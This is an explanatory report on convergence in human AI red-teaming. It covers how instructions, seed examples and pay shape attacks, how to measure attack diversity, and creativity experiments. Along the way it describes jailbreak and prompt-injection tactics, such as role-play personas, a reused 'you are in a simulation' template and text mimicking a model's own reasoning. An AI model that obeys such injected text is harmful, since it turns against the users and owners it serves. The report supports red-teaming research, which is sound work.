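# How examples, earlier attacks and feedback narrow what human red-teamers produce

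## What contracted red-teamers are shown, and what convergence means

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on behalf of its owner, to find its faults before someone hostile does. According to *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), it began with military exercises that simulated an enemy's tactics, then spread to computer security and business. In AI, a red-teamer writes messages to a model, or plants text in the files and web pages it will read, to make it misbehave, for example by giving dangerous instructions, insulting a user or leaking private data. A 2023 US executive order called AI red-teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". However, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of such exercises, or on how to assess them.

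Companies that build models commission most of this work. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft runs an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts for the same purpose, announced in July in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Firms that put AI into their own products also need red-teamers. The 17 Chinese practitioners whom Ren and colleagues interviewed worked on shopping, school and therapy applications, among others, and two of them belonged to outsourcing firms.

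Some attackers are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Others are specialist contractors. The staffing company Mercor has advertised a job, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, that pays $70 to $84 an hour for designing hostile prompts on misinformation, fraud, biosecurity and similar subjects. Contest entrants work for prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company relaunched its public arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money.

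Companies use the resulting attacks in training, as examples of what a model should resist, and in testing, as prompts they can give each new version. In both uses, a small amount of human writing represents a much larger range of possible misuse. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red-teamers' own, then used an automatic classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request.

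Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red*, a paper on an AI attacker that OpenAI trained, that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in limited datasets. The models learn to resist those patterns but stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A thousand attacks that share one method may teach a model little more than fifty of them would.

### Anthropic's campaign of 2022

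*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran an early red-teaming campaign. Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, 307 of them mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a freelancing site. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. The worker first typed a short description of the plan, then talked to an AI assistant without knowing which of several models it was. After every turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Five conversations made up one task, and workers could take on more tasks.

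Anthropic used the choices between replies to train a preference model, a program that scores how harmless a reply is. Two safety methods used these scores. In rejection sampling, the system generated sixteen replies and kept the two scored least harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, Anthropic trained the assistant to produce replies with high scores. The crowd's conversations therefore shaped the safeguards directly, and anything the crowd never tried could not influence them in this way.

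The instructions, reprinted in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), asked workers to make "the AI behave badly". They encouraged creativity, discouraged obvious profanity and listed four sample topics, introduced with the request "please make up your own!" Workers could ask for the assistant's view of people from different cultures, steer an ordinary conversation into inappropriate territory, ask for help with a crime such as robbing a bank, or draw out offensive views indirectly, for instance by having the assistant discuss a subject the way an extremist would.

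About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The dataset therefore mostly reflects the habits of a small group, although many more people contributed to it.

Some of those habits were poor. Ganguli and colleagues found workers reusing a fill-in-the-blank request for an insulting word, changing only the target and the first letter. Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however much thought had gone into them, so a template that produced an attack in seconds raised their hourly earnings. (The economics of such piece rates are a subject of their own.)

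The gaps in the data were arguably more serious than the repetition. When Anthropic's researchers attacked the models informally themselves, they found successful kinds of attack that the crowd's data lacked, including role-play, in which the attacker asks a helpful model to act as a malevolent character. The data also held no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the models' training had included code. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had chosen to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They write that it is "unclear how to strike the right balance" on how much to prescribe.

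Ganguli and colleagues report no comparison group that worked without the list of four sample topics, so their data cannot show how much the topics narrowed the attacks. Some evidence suggests that they had an effect. When reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by the harm they aimed at, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common tags, and the list had opened with cultural stereotypes. But many people would think of these harms unprompted. The topics also don't explain the role-play gap well, because the suggestion about an extremist's manner was close to role-play and the crowd still did not try it.

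### Four ways attackers see earlier patterns

Contracted attackers rarely start from nothing. Earlier patterns reach them through instructions, seed examples, attack libraries and feedback on success.

Instructions influence which attacks red-teamers try, even when they contain no example attacks. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them with human attackers, and found that the instructions vary in thirteen ways, including length, the definition of harm and the limits on what attackers may do. A 2021 exercise at Meta, for example, defined three kinds of offensive language and capped messages at 30 words, which leaves little room for an elaborate fiction. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees, at a large Chinese social media platform, worked in a team of four who divided a list of keywords among themselves. Their discussions stayed within the assigned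 words and had no broader goal.

There can be good reasons to give red-teamers narrow instructions. The data company Scale AI recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, because the same code can serve a defender or an intruder (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026). A second advertisement, Mercor's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026), asks red-teamers to follow "taxonomies, benchmarks, and playbooks". Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses open-ended instructions for exploring new risks, and fixed domains and threat models for structured tests. They add that a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen directs people to specific tasks.

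Seed examples are samples that attackers see before writing their own, and they vary in how much they reveal. Anthropic gave workers a list of topics and mostly let them choose the method. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, revealed more in an exercise on regional stereotypes by providing cards with strategy hints, including a persona role-play, for participants who struggled to attack. A complete sample attack reveals the most because it supplies a target, a method and wording. Experiments on creative work have tested how such examples affect the people who read them.

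An attack library is a collection of earlier attacks or methods that attackers can consult while they work. Ren and colleagues describe companies that keep databases of examples and ready-made prompt templates. Libraries can also form by accident. Anthropic published its attacks for other researchers, so anyone preparing for a new campaign can read them. During the original project, Anthropic encouraged the workers who reviewed finished attacks to post interesting dialogues in a shared Slack channel. A similar channel for attackers would work as a library.

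Feedback on success is the least obvious of the four, because it shows attackers their own earlier patterns and marks some of them as worth repeating. The simplest feedback is the model's reply. Anthropic's workers saw two replies per turn and received no outside score, so they judged for themselves what had worked. Their judgement was a rough guide. When three reviewers rated the same conversations, agreement among the worker and the reviewers was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Contest entrants get more definite feedback, since the organisers' verdict decides who wins money.

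### Anchoring, fixation and convergence

Anchoring means staying close to a given starting point. A worker who reads the suggestion about robbing a bank and then asks about burgling a house has anchored on it. In creativity research, fixation means reusing features of an example, often without noticing and even after being warned not to. If fixation occurs in red-teaming, inviting workers to "make up your own" will not reliably prevent it, because they may believe they have done so.

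Convergence is a fall in the variety of attacks across a group or over time, whatever its cause. It describes a collection of attacks, whereas anchoring can happen to a single attacker. If every attacker receives a different example and stays close to it, all of them have anchored, but the group's attacks may remain varied.

It also matters whether attacks converge in the harm they aim at, the tactic they use or their wording. A thousand role-play requests about a thousand different crimes would look diverse to a buyer who counts topics but not to one who counts tactics. Measures of diversity differ largely in whether they capture harm, tactic or wording.

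### Why attacks come out alike

The most obvious explanation for convergence is that attackers copy patterns they see in the instructions, an example or a library. If so, whoever chose that material would need to fix the problem.

But attackers who have seen none of each other's work can still find the same real weakness. GPT-Red, OpenAI's AI attacker, wrote text that imitates the target model's private reasoning, so that the model treats an attacker's command as part of its own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues note that another research group found the same attack at about the same time. Such attacks succeeded at rates reaching 95% or more against GPT-5.1, one of OpenAI's 2025 models, so it is not surprising that separate searches found them. This kind of similarity is useful to a company because criminals will probably also find a weakness that several independent attackers have found.

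The training of GPT-Red also hints that the target affects how varied attacks are, though its attackers were AI models, not people. In preliminary runs against a single defending model, the attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies because the same approach kept working against it. Wallace and colleagues found that adding many defenders with different strengths pushed the attackers to look for each one's particular weakness.

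Attackers may also repeat whatever earns money fastest. The fill-in-the-blank template that some of Anthropic's red-teamers used looks like an example, because it was quick to use. Nothing in the instructions suggested it, and Ganguli and colleagues doubt that its users thought much about whether it was effective or useful.

Similar transcripts alone do not show which of these causes produced them, but each cause can be tested. If workers are copying the examples, a fresh group shown different examples should produce different attacks. If the model has a real weakness, both groups should exploit it, and do so less once the company repairs it. If workers are repeating attacks for pay, there should be long runs from the same few workers, and these should shrink when the payment rule changes. In practice the causes probably mix. For example, one worker may find a real weakness, see it confirmed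 in the model's reply, and use it two hundred times because the pay scheme makes that worthwhile. Removing the seed examples would do little good in that case.

### Why variety in human attacks matters in 2026

A company that only wants more successful attacks can now get them more cheaply from a model than from people. In July 2026 OpenAI compared its model GPT-Red with human red-teamers on prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The test used scenarios from a public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Even GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it could write only one attack and could not practise on the target.

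OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the contest's human attacks against that model, none worked. OpenAI would have learned very little about GPT-5.6 from more attacks in the same style.

The contest had fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so the comparison did not measure the ability to invent new ones. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. They also report that it had less training on attacks spread over several turns, attacks through images, and attempts to obtain forbidden content. OpenAI continues to use human red-teamers alongside it.

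New human ideas may even be more valuable than before. GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or a general hint about strategy, so a person who discovers a tactic could give it to GPT-Red to produce variations. Another copy of a familiar attack gives GPT-Red nothing new to work with.

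## Measuring whether attacks have converged

Anyone who pays for new attacks needs a way to tell a new idea from another copy, and should choose it before the first attacker starts work. The common measures of variety often disagree. Someone who picks among them afterwards can usually find one that flatters the campaign. A short written plan should settle:

- what counts as one attack (a message, a whole conversation, or every attempt, including abandoned ones)
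- a list of tactics and a separate list of harms, defined clearly enough that two people would label the same attack alike
- which measures of variety to report, and the software behind each
- how many attacks to compare at a time, and how to weight people who write far more than others
- which attackers will see no seed example, so that there is something to compare the rest with

### Wording, tactic and harm

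Attacks with different harmful goals can still have nearly identical wording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public prompt-injection contest with 464 participants. One person wrote 63 of the successful attacks, all nearly identical in wording, from a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation. The template worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on 9 of its 13 models. A buyer who counted harmful goals would call those 63 attacks varied.

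Attacks can also be similar in one respect and varied in another. A campaign that targets a single harm is uniform in harm by design, however many tactics its attackers find. A paraphrase can change nearly every word of an attack without changing its tactic or its harm.

Software that compares texts by meaning tends to mix tactic and harm together. It usually works on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this at OpenAI while training AI attackers. Two of the attacks they discuss asked for satirical opinion pieces aimed at different groups of people. The targets differed but the pattern was the same. They therefore removed from each embedding the part that the attacks'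 goals could account for:

style part = h − hP

Here h is the attack's embedding and P projects onto the span of the goals' embeddings. Two versions of their attacker scored almost the same on overall diversity (0.15 and 0.14) but clearly differed on style diversity (0.38 and 0.48). The same subtraction should work on human attacks, although labelling tactics by hand gives results that are easier to explain.

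### Measures of wording and meaning

The cheapest check is for exact duplicates. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each text, and identical texts have identical fingerprints.

duplicate share = 1 − (distinct texts ÷ all texts)

Dziemian and colleagues used MD5 hashes to remove repeats aimed at the same model and scenario, so the same text sent to ten models would still count ten times. Text that differs by a single character also counts as new. This method would have kept most of the prompts that some of Anthropic's workers made from a fill-in-the-blank template, because they changed a word each time. Deleting duplicates before measuring variety, without reporting how many there were, also makes a repetitive campaign look more varied than it was.

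Self-BLEU catches partial repetition. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. In Self-BLEU, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2018 with a testing platform called Texygen, the references are the other texts in the same collection. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives the formula as

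Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σ BLEU(attack i, all the other attacks)

with n the number of attacks. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the attacks are alike. Many papers subtract it from 1, so it is worth checking which way a reported figure points.

This measure can score paraphrases as varied. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes somewhat different situations, and the other mostly reorders the same sentence. The reordered set scored 0.593 and the more varied set 0.486 on the subtracted scale, where higher means more varied. An attacker who thoroughly rewords a seed example would therefore look original by this measure.

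Mean pairwise embedding distance is meant to capture meaning instead:

D = average of [1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] over all pairs of attacks

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues credit the version they tested to Cox and colleagues, who worked on crowd ideation in 2021. The measure is popular and easy to compute, but averaging over all pairs can hide how few distinct attacks there are. Suppose a campaign yields fifty near-copies of one attack and fifty near-copies of a completely different one. D is then about 0.5, which looks reasonably diverse even though the hundred attacks contain only two ideas.

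D also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. With m equally common kinds of attack that have nothing in common, D equals 1 − 1/m, so going from ten kinds to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) reports a related problem in training AI attackers. When the reward was the average distance from all earlier attacks, an attacker could find one outlying attack and keep repeating it. The researchers switched to comparing each attack with its 16 nearest neighbours. The version that used all earlier attacks had a higher mean distance (0.411 against 0.391) but scored lower on the three other diversity measures, in one case only barely. For a human campaign, it is useful to measure the average distance from each attack to its single nearest neighbour alongside D. In the example of the two ideas, this average would be close to zero.

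The Vendi score avoids the flattening. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K that holds the similarity of every pair of attacks, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly unlike. They divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1 and describe how the collection divides among independent directions of difference. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score can be interpreted as the number of distinct attacks. It is 1 if all n attacks are identical and n if they are all completely different. Two attacks with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated kinds of attack doubles the score.

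The usefulness of the Vendi score depends on the similarities used to compute it. If K comes from ordinary embeddings, attacks that share one tactic can still get a high score because their subjects differ. A buyer interested in tactics could compute K from the style part of the embeddings, or from tactic labels.

### The effective number of tactics

With tactic labels, the calculation becomes simple enough to do by hand. Let pₜ be the share of attacks that use tactic t. The entropy H measures how evenly the attacks spread over the tactics, and its exponential is the effective number of tactics:

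H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

effective number = exp(H)

Friedman and Dieng trace the idea to ecology, where Hill (1973) and Jost (2006) wrote about the effective number of species in a population. This effective number is a special case of the Vendi score. The two formulas give the same answer if two attacks count as identical when they share a tactic and completely different when they do not. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves the connection for a wider family of such numbers.

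If 100 attacks are spread evenly over ten tactics, each tactic's share is 0.1, H is ln 10, or 2.30, and the effective number is 10. If 70 of the attacks instead use one tactic and the other 30 are spread evenly over the remaining nine, the large tactic contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.25 to H, and the nine small ones together contribute −0.3 × ln(0.3/9) = 1.02. H falls to 1.27 and the effective number to about 3.6, although a plain count would still give ten tactics.

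The effective number of tactics depends heavily on the list. If someone merges twenty-seven tactics into nine, the number falls although no attack has changed, and it can never exceed the number of entries on the list. So two campaigns are comparable only if the same list was used for both. The formula also treats every pair of tactics as equally different, even though two kinds of false authority are more alike than false authority and role-play. A large "other" category is a warning sign, because any new tactics will be grouped there.

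Dziemian and colleagues built their list of strategies from the attacks. A language model described the strategies in each submission, a program grouped the descriptions into nearly a thousand clusters, and a second model and then the researchers reduced these to 27 strategies. Attempts had about four labels on average. The entropy formula needs shares that sum to 1, so an attack with four labels should add a quarter to each, or the labellers should name one main tactic. A list made this way fits the data better than one written in advance, but it is finished too late to guide the plan. A reasonable compromise is to start with a written list, revise it once after a pilot, and relabel everything.

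### Agreement with human judgement

Recent tests mostly favour measures of meaning over measures of wording, but none of the tests below used attacks by human red-teamers. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve measures on short sentences and found that those based on wording overrated variety, giving high scores even to randomly shuffled words. They compared the measures with a language model's ratings, which matched the choices of trained human annotators 80.6% of the time. When the model was asked only to pick the more varied of two sets, it chose the second in 87% of cases, even when their order was randomly swapped. Zhang and colleagues therefore had it score each set instead, and anyone who uses a model to judge attacks should probably do the same.

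*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three kinds of diversity measure on creative writing, based on scores from a model judge, embeddings and word runs. The measures correlated moderately with one another, between 0.55 and 0.67. The word-run measures neared their maximum once the judge's score reached 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising. A red-teaming campaign could therefore score near the maximum on a word-run measure when a reader would still find its attacks fairly repetitive.

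The evidence on mean pairwise distance is mixed. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested a new measure on a benchmark that Tevet and Berant built in 2021 from human diversity labels, and a sentence-embedding baseline separated varied from repetitive sets better than the new measure did. However, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against using mean pairwise distance in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in how many topics they covered, how evenly they covered them, or how unlike the topics were, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the collections correctly. Graph entropy had the highest average correlation with the true order, at 0.88. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, and mean pairwise distance did worse than both.

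These results are compatible because telling a clearly repetitive set from a clearly varied one is easier than ranking large collections that differ in one respect. Su and colleagues also used Wikipedia topics, rather than people's judgments of variety, to define the correct ranking. Their results for mean distance also changed with the embedding model, which is a good reason to name the model in the plan and keep it fixed.

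Human judgements of diversity can also be skewed. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), evaluators tended to ignore opening text that the samples shared, while the automatic score included it. In red-teaming, the shared opening may be the whole tactic, so reviewers need instructions not to skip it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that people may rate a set of poor stories as less varied than it is. Reviewers could likewise underrate the variety of failed attacks, so hiding the outcomes from them would help.

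It is still useful to have people read a sample. Beutel and colleagues found that one AI attacker's output seemed highly diverse by their metrics but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". A simple check is to give two reviewers the same fifty random attacks and have them sort these into piles by method. If they make six piles where the software suggests thirty distinct attacks, the piles are the better guide to how varied the tactics are.

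### Measuring copying

A low effective number does not show that anyone copied, because the pay or a weakness shared by the targets can also lead people to write similar attacks. To measure copying, researchers need a second group that has the same task, targets and pay but sees no seed example.

copying effect = share using the seed tactic after seeing it − share using it without seeing it

Suppose 60% of attacks from red-teamers who saw the seed use its tactic, compared with 35% from those who didn't. The seed accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points, and the other 35 points are attacks that would probably have used the tactic anyway. A buyer with data from only the first group would attribute all 60 points to the seed, more than twice its actual effect. The subtraction is valid only if the groups were alike to begin with, which in practice requires random assignment.

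The subtraction is worth repeating for harm and wording, because a complete sample attack supplies both as well as a method. Attackers might take up the seed's subject and ignore its method. Long runs of the seed's own words are the clearest sign of its influence, since a group that never saw the seed will rarely produce them.

Copying can increase variety when the seed shows a neglected tactic. Suppose attackers without a seed use role-play in 90% of attacks and false authority in 10%, while attackers shown a seed that demonstrates false authority use role-play in 60% and false authority in 40%. The copying effect is 30 percentage points, and the effective number of tactics rises from 1.4 to 2.0.

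Embeddings are another, less reliable way to measure copying. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) measured the average distance of AI-written attacks from their seeds and, separately, from one another. GPTFuzzer, which mutates attack templates written by people, scored 0.91 for distance from seeds and 0.65 for distance among attacks, so its attacks were far from the seeds in meaning but still fairly similar to one another. The paper's own method, which uses no seed instructions, scored 0.89 and 0.93 for distance from seeds on its two datasets. By that measure, GPTFuzzer's attacks look about as independent as attacks written without seeds, even though GPTFuzzer relies on templates. Distance from seeds can therefore fail to detect a borrowed method, and it means little without a comparison group.

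Pooling groups that saw different seeds can also hide anchoring. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the variety of a mixed population, which for two groups of equal size becomes

D(pooled) = ¼ D(A) + ¼ D(B) + ½ D(A, B)

where D(A, B) is the average distance between an attack from one group and an attack from the other. If each group stays close to its own seed, D(A) and D(B) might be 0.2 and D(A, B) 0.8. The pooled figure is then 0.5. To find out how people respond to seeds, the variety within each group is the figure to look at.

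### Volume, prolific authors and successes

Several of these measures change with the number of attacks, even when attackers behave the same way. Twenty attacks drawn at random from ten equally common tactics give an effective number just under 8 on average, because some tactics don't appear. A hundred attacks give about 9.5. With Self-BLEU, however, a larger collection tends to look more repetitive, because each extra attack is another text for the rest to overlap with.

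The remedy is to compare samples of equal size. If one group wrote 2,000 attacks and another 300, the analyst can draw 300 at random from the larger group, compute the measure, repeat this several hundred times, and report the average and the spread. The same method works for comparing the first week of a campaign with the last.

Prolific authors are harder to deal with. Suppose ten people take part. One submits 910 attacks, all role-play, and the other nine submit ten each, one for each of ten tactics. Role-play makes up 92% of the collection and the effective number is 1.6. If every author counts equally, the calculation uses each person's own mix of tactics:

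pₜ = average over authors of (author's attacks using t ÷ all that author's attacks)

Role-play's share drops to 19% and the effective number rises to 9.6. The earlier figures describe the data that the company would train on, and the new ones describe how the attackers typically behaved, so a report should contain both. The gap between them can be large in real campaigns because a small minority of attackers may write most of the data, as happened with Anthropic's 2022 data.

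The drawback of equal weights is that someone who wrote one attack counts as much as someone who wrote fifty. A cruder alternative is a cap, and a buyer could take at most twenty attacks from each author. Su and colleagues took at most five sentences from any one Wikipedia article for a similar reason.

It also helps to compute D only over pairs of attacks by different people. If those pairs are far apart while the overall D is low, individuals are repeating themselves and the group has not settled on a common approach. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, four of the five widely reusable templates each came from a single participant. They acknowledge that one person using a strategy heavily can bias their strategy counts, but they did not correct for this because they saw no clearly right way to do so.

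Finally, the results depend heavily on whether the measures cover all attempts or only successes. Suppose attackers split their attempts equally between two tactics, one of which works 40% of the time and the other 4%. The effective number of tactics is 2.0 among attempts and about 1.4 among successes. It is lower among successes because the target model resisted the second tactic more often, not because the attackers converged. Zhao and colleagues measured the diversity of successful attacks only, which suits a study of what AI attackers can add to training data but would be an unfair way to judge human attackers.

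Measuring the variety of attempts alone can mislead in the other direction, because nonsensical attempts also count as varied. Beutel and colleagues found that an AI attacker could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks to discourage this. A human red-teamer with a variety target could also add arbitrary text.

A report should give convergence measures for both attempts and successes, and state what each count includes. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts, 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging, and 8,648 successes, so the success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. If the attempts are varied but the successes are not, the target's weaknesses are the more likely explanation. The cause is more likely to be the attackers, their pay or what they were shown if the attempts are already uniform.

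## How examples change what people write

Many experiments on crowd work and creativity have compared people who saw an example with people who did not. None of the experiments below used red-teamers, so they are indirect evidence about attacks. In most of them, people reused features of the example they saw. The results are less consistent on whether a warning prevents this and whether the reuse makes the work worse.

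### Sample questions in crowd-written datasets

Researchers who build tests of language understanding often pay crowdworkers to write the questions, and include a few sample questions in the instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets made this way. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the samples, usually two to four words long, and searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the workers' questions.

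In one striking case, a set of questions about how long events last, all three samples asked "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although English has other ways to ask. In another, DROP, a dataset that tests numerical reasoning about a passage, 70% of the samples and 62.5% of the workers' questions asked how many yards, points, touchdowns or similar things the passage mentioned.

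These averages cannot show how much the workers copied, because several of the patterns are common in ordinary English. For four of the datasets, the pattern was "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", and many people would write such questions without seeing an example. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets with similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. But they acknowledge that they know of no collection of naturally occurring questions for comparison.

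The paper's appendix reports a small but more informative experiment, in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with or without the sample questions. On the event-duration task, 68% of the questions used "how long" when the instructions had samples and 38% when they did not. On the other task, which tests whether a reader can work out who or what a phrase refers to, 32% of the questions asked "what is the name" with samples and 8% without. The students also used fewer question patterns when they had samples: four instead of ten on the first task, and five instead of nine on the second.

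More than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared without the samples. But ten people is a very small number, and graduate students may not behave like crowdworkers. Parmar and colleagues do not report whether the same students wrote both sets of questions. If they did, the order would matter, because students who saw the samples first could still be influenced by them when writing the other set.

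In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples. In Quoref, for instance, 36% of the samples asked for a name, compared with 57% of the workers' questions in the training set and 60% in the test set. Parmar and colleagues point out that these five datasets had relatively many samples, so more examples do not necessarily solve the problem.

The evidence for this is mixed. One of the five, MultiRC, had only seven samples, and just one contained the pattern, "what" plus a verb, so the pattern's rise to about 40% probably reflects ordinary English. In another, ROPES, the pattern became more common in the training questions but less common in the test questions. WinoGrande had the most samples, 19, and its workers used the pattern less often than it appeared in the samples. A safer conclusion is that extra samples may help little if they repeat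 the pattern of the first few.

Repetition of this kind can also weaken the models trained on it. Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on the DROP questions that contained the pattern. It scored 75.7 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 31.8 on questions without it. When trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9 respectively. DROP had the largest gap of the seven datasets they tested, and it tests reading rather than safety. But Wallace and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in models trained on limited sets of attacks.

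### The kind of example matters

Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, varied the examples directly. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to reword sentences, mostly questions about university courses, without changing the meaning. Workers could take part in only one version of the task. Each version produced 200 paraphrases, and the researchers checked them all by hand.

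Four of the versions differed only in the sample paraphrases. PINC is the share of short word sequences in a paraphrase that do not appear in the original sentence, so a higher score means more of the wording has changed.

| Samples that workers saw | Meaning preserved | Distinct paraphrases | PINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with new words and new grammar | 74% | 99% | 68 |
| Two with new words only | 90% | 93% | 55 |
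| One with new words, one with new grammar | 89% | 87% | 58 |
| None | 84% | 95% | 63 |

Workers who saw samples that only swapped words stayed much closer to the original sentence and made far fewer mistakes than workers who saw samples that also changed the grammar. Both differences were statistically significant.

Taking the samples away did not make the paraphrases more varied. Workers without samples scored 63, slightly below those who had seen the more adventurous samples, though the difference may be due to chance. People without examples still have their own habits, and a good example can show them that they are free to do more.

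The sentence that workers had to reword influenced them too. In another version of the task, Jiang and colleagues had workers reword someone else's paraphrase, chosen because it was already very different from the original. PINC rose to 74, but only 68% of the resulting paraphrases kept the original meaning.

One limit of the study is that PINC compares each paraphrase with its original, not with other workers' paraphrases, so it measures anchoring better than convergence. Another is that workers in all four groups could earn a bonus for matching someone else's paraphrase, which might have encouraged safe answers. This probably made little difference, since PINC was 66 without a bonus and 69 when the bonus rewarded unique paraphrases instead.

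### Experiments on design and imagination

Psychologists had found similar copying long before crowd work existed. In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design objects such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people, and showed some of them an example design first. Smith later summarised the results with Ward and Schumacher in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (1993). People who had seen an example were more likely to use its features, including unsuitable ones and ones they had been told not to use.

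People who saw an example also tended to leave out what it left out. The sample measuring cup had no overflow device, and their designs often lacked one too. An omission like this is harder to notice than a copied feature, because the finished design contains no sign of it.

The designers may have copied because practical problems have few good solutions and they could not think of another, so Smith and colleagues chose tasks with no wrong answers. They asked 94 psychology students to invent toys and creatures for an imaginary planet. The students had 20 minutes per task to draw as many as they could. Before each task, about half of the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. All three example creatures had four legs, antennae and a tail.

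Of the creatures drawn by students who had seen the examples, 37% had a tail, compared with 15% in the other group, and 17% had antennae, compared with 5%. Four legs were also slightly more common, but that difference could be chance. The toys showed the same tendency. Most of the creatures still did not have these features, so the examples only partly determined what students drew.

A second experiment, with 91 students, put a 23-minute delay between the examples and one of the tasks. The students still copied from the examples, and the delay did not significantly reduce the copying.

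The third experiment is the most relevant to anyone who writes instructions. Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four groups of 20. One group saw no examples. The other three saw the example creatures, and two of these also received an extra instruction. They told one group that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas "as different as possible" from them. They told the other group that the examples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable. The researchers then averaged the shares of creatures with antennae, a tail and four legs:

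- 16% for students who saw no examples
- 25% for students who saw examples and had no extra instruction
- 33% for students who had to be different
- 44% for students who had to stay close

The students told to be different copied significantly more than those who had seen no examples. They also copied more than the students given no extra instruction, though this difference may be due to chance. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warning. The warning also did not name the features to avoid, so a student could have drawn a creature that looked quite different overall but still had a tail.

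### How well these findings hold up

The copying in these imagination tasks is fairly well established. *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity* (Marsh, Landau and Hicks, 1996) found it in three further experiments, and participants copied more when they saw more examples. Ward, Patterson and colleagues list studies in which people copied despite instructions not to while inventing toys, animals, carpets and names for categories.

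It is more doubtful that copying makes people less creative. Marsh, Landau and Hicks also looked at the number of designs, how elaborate they were, and the features that the examples did not share, and found no evidence that the examples had limited people's creativity. Someone who copies a tail from an example may still invent the rest of the design. For a red-teaming buyer, copying therefore matters more when people borrow a tactic, which may be most of what makes an attack useful, than when they borrow an opening phrase.

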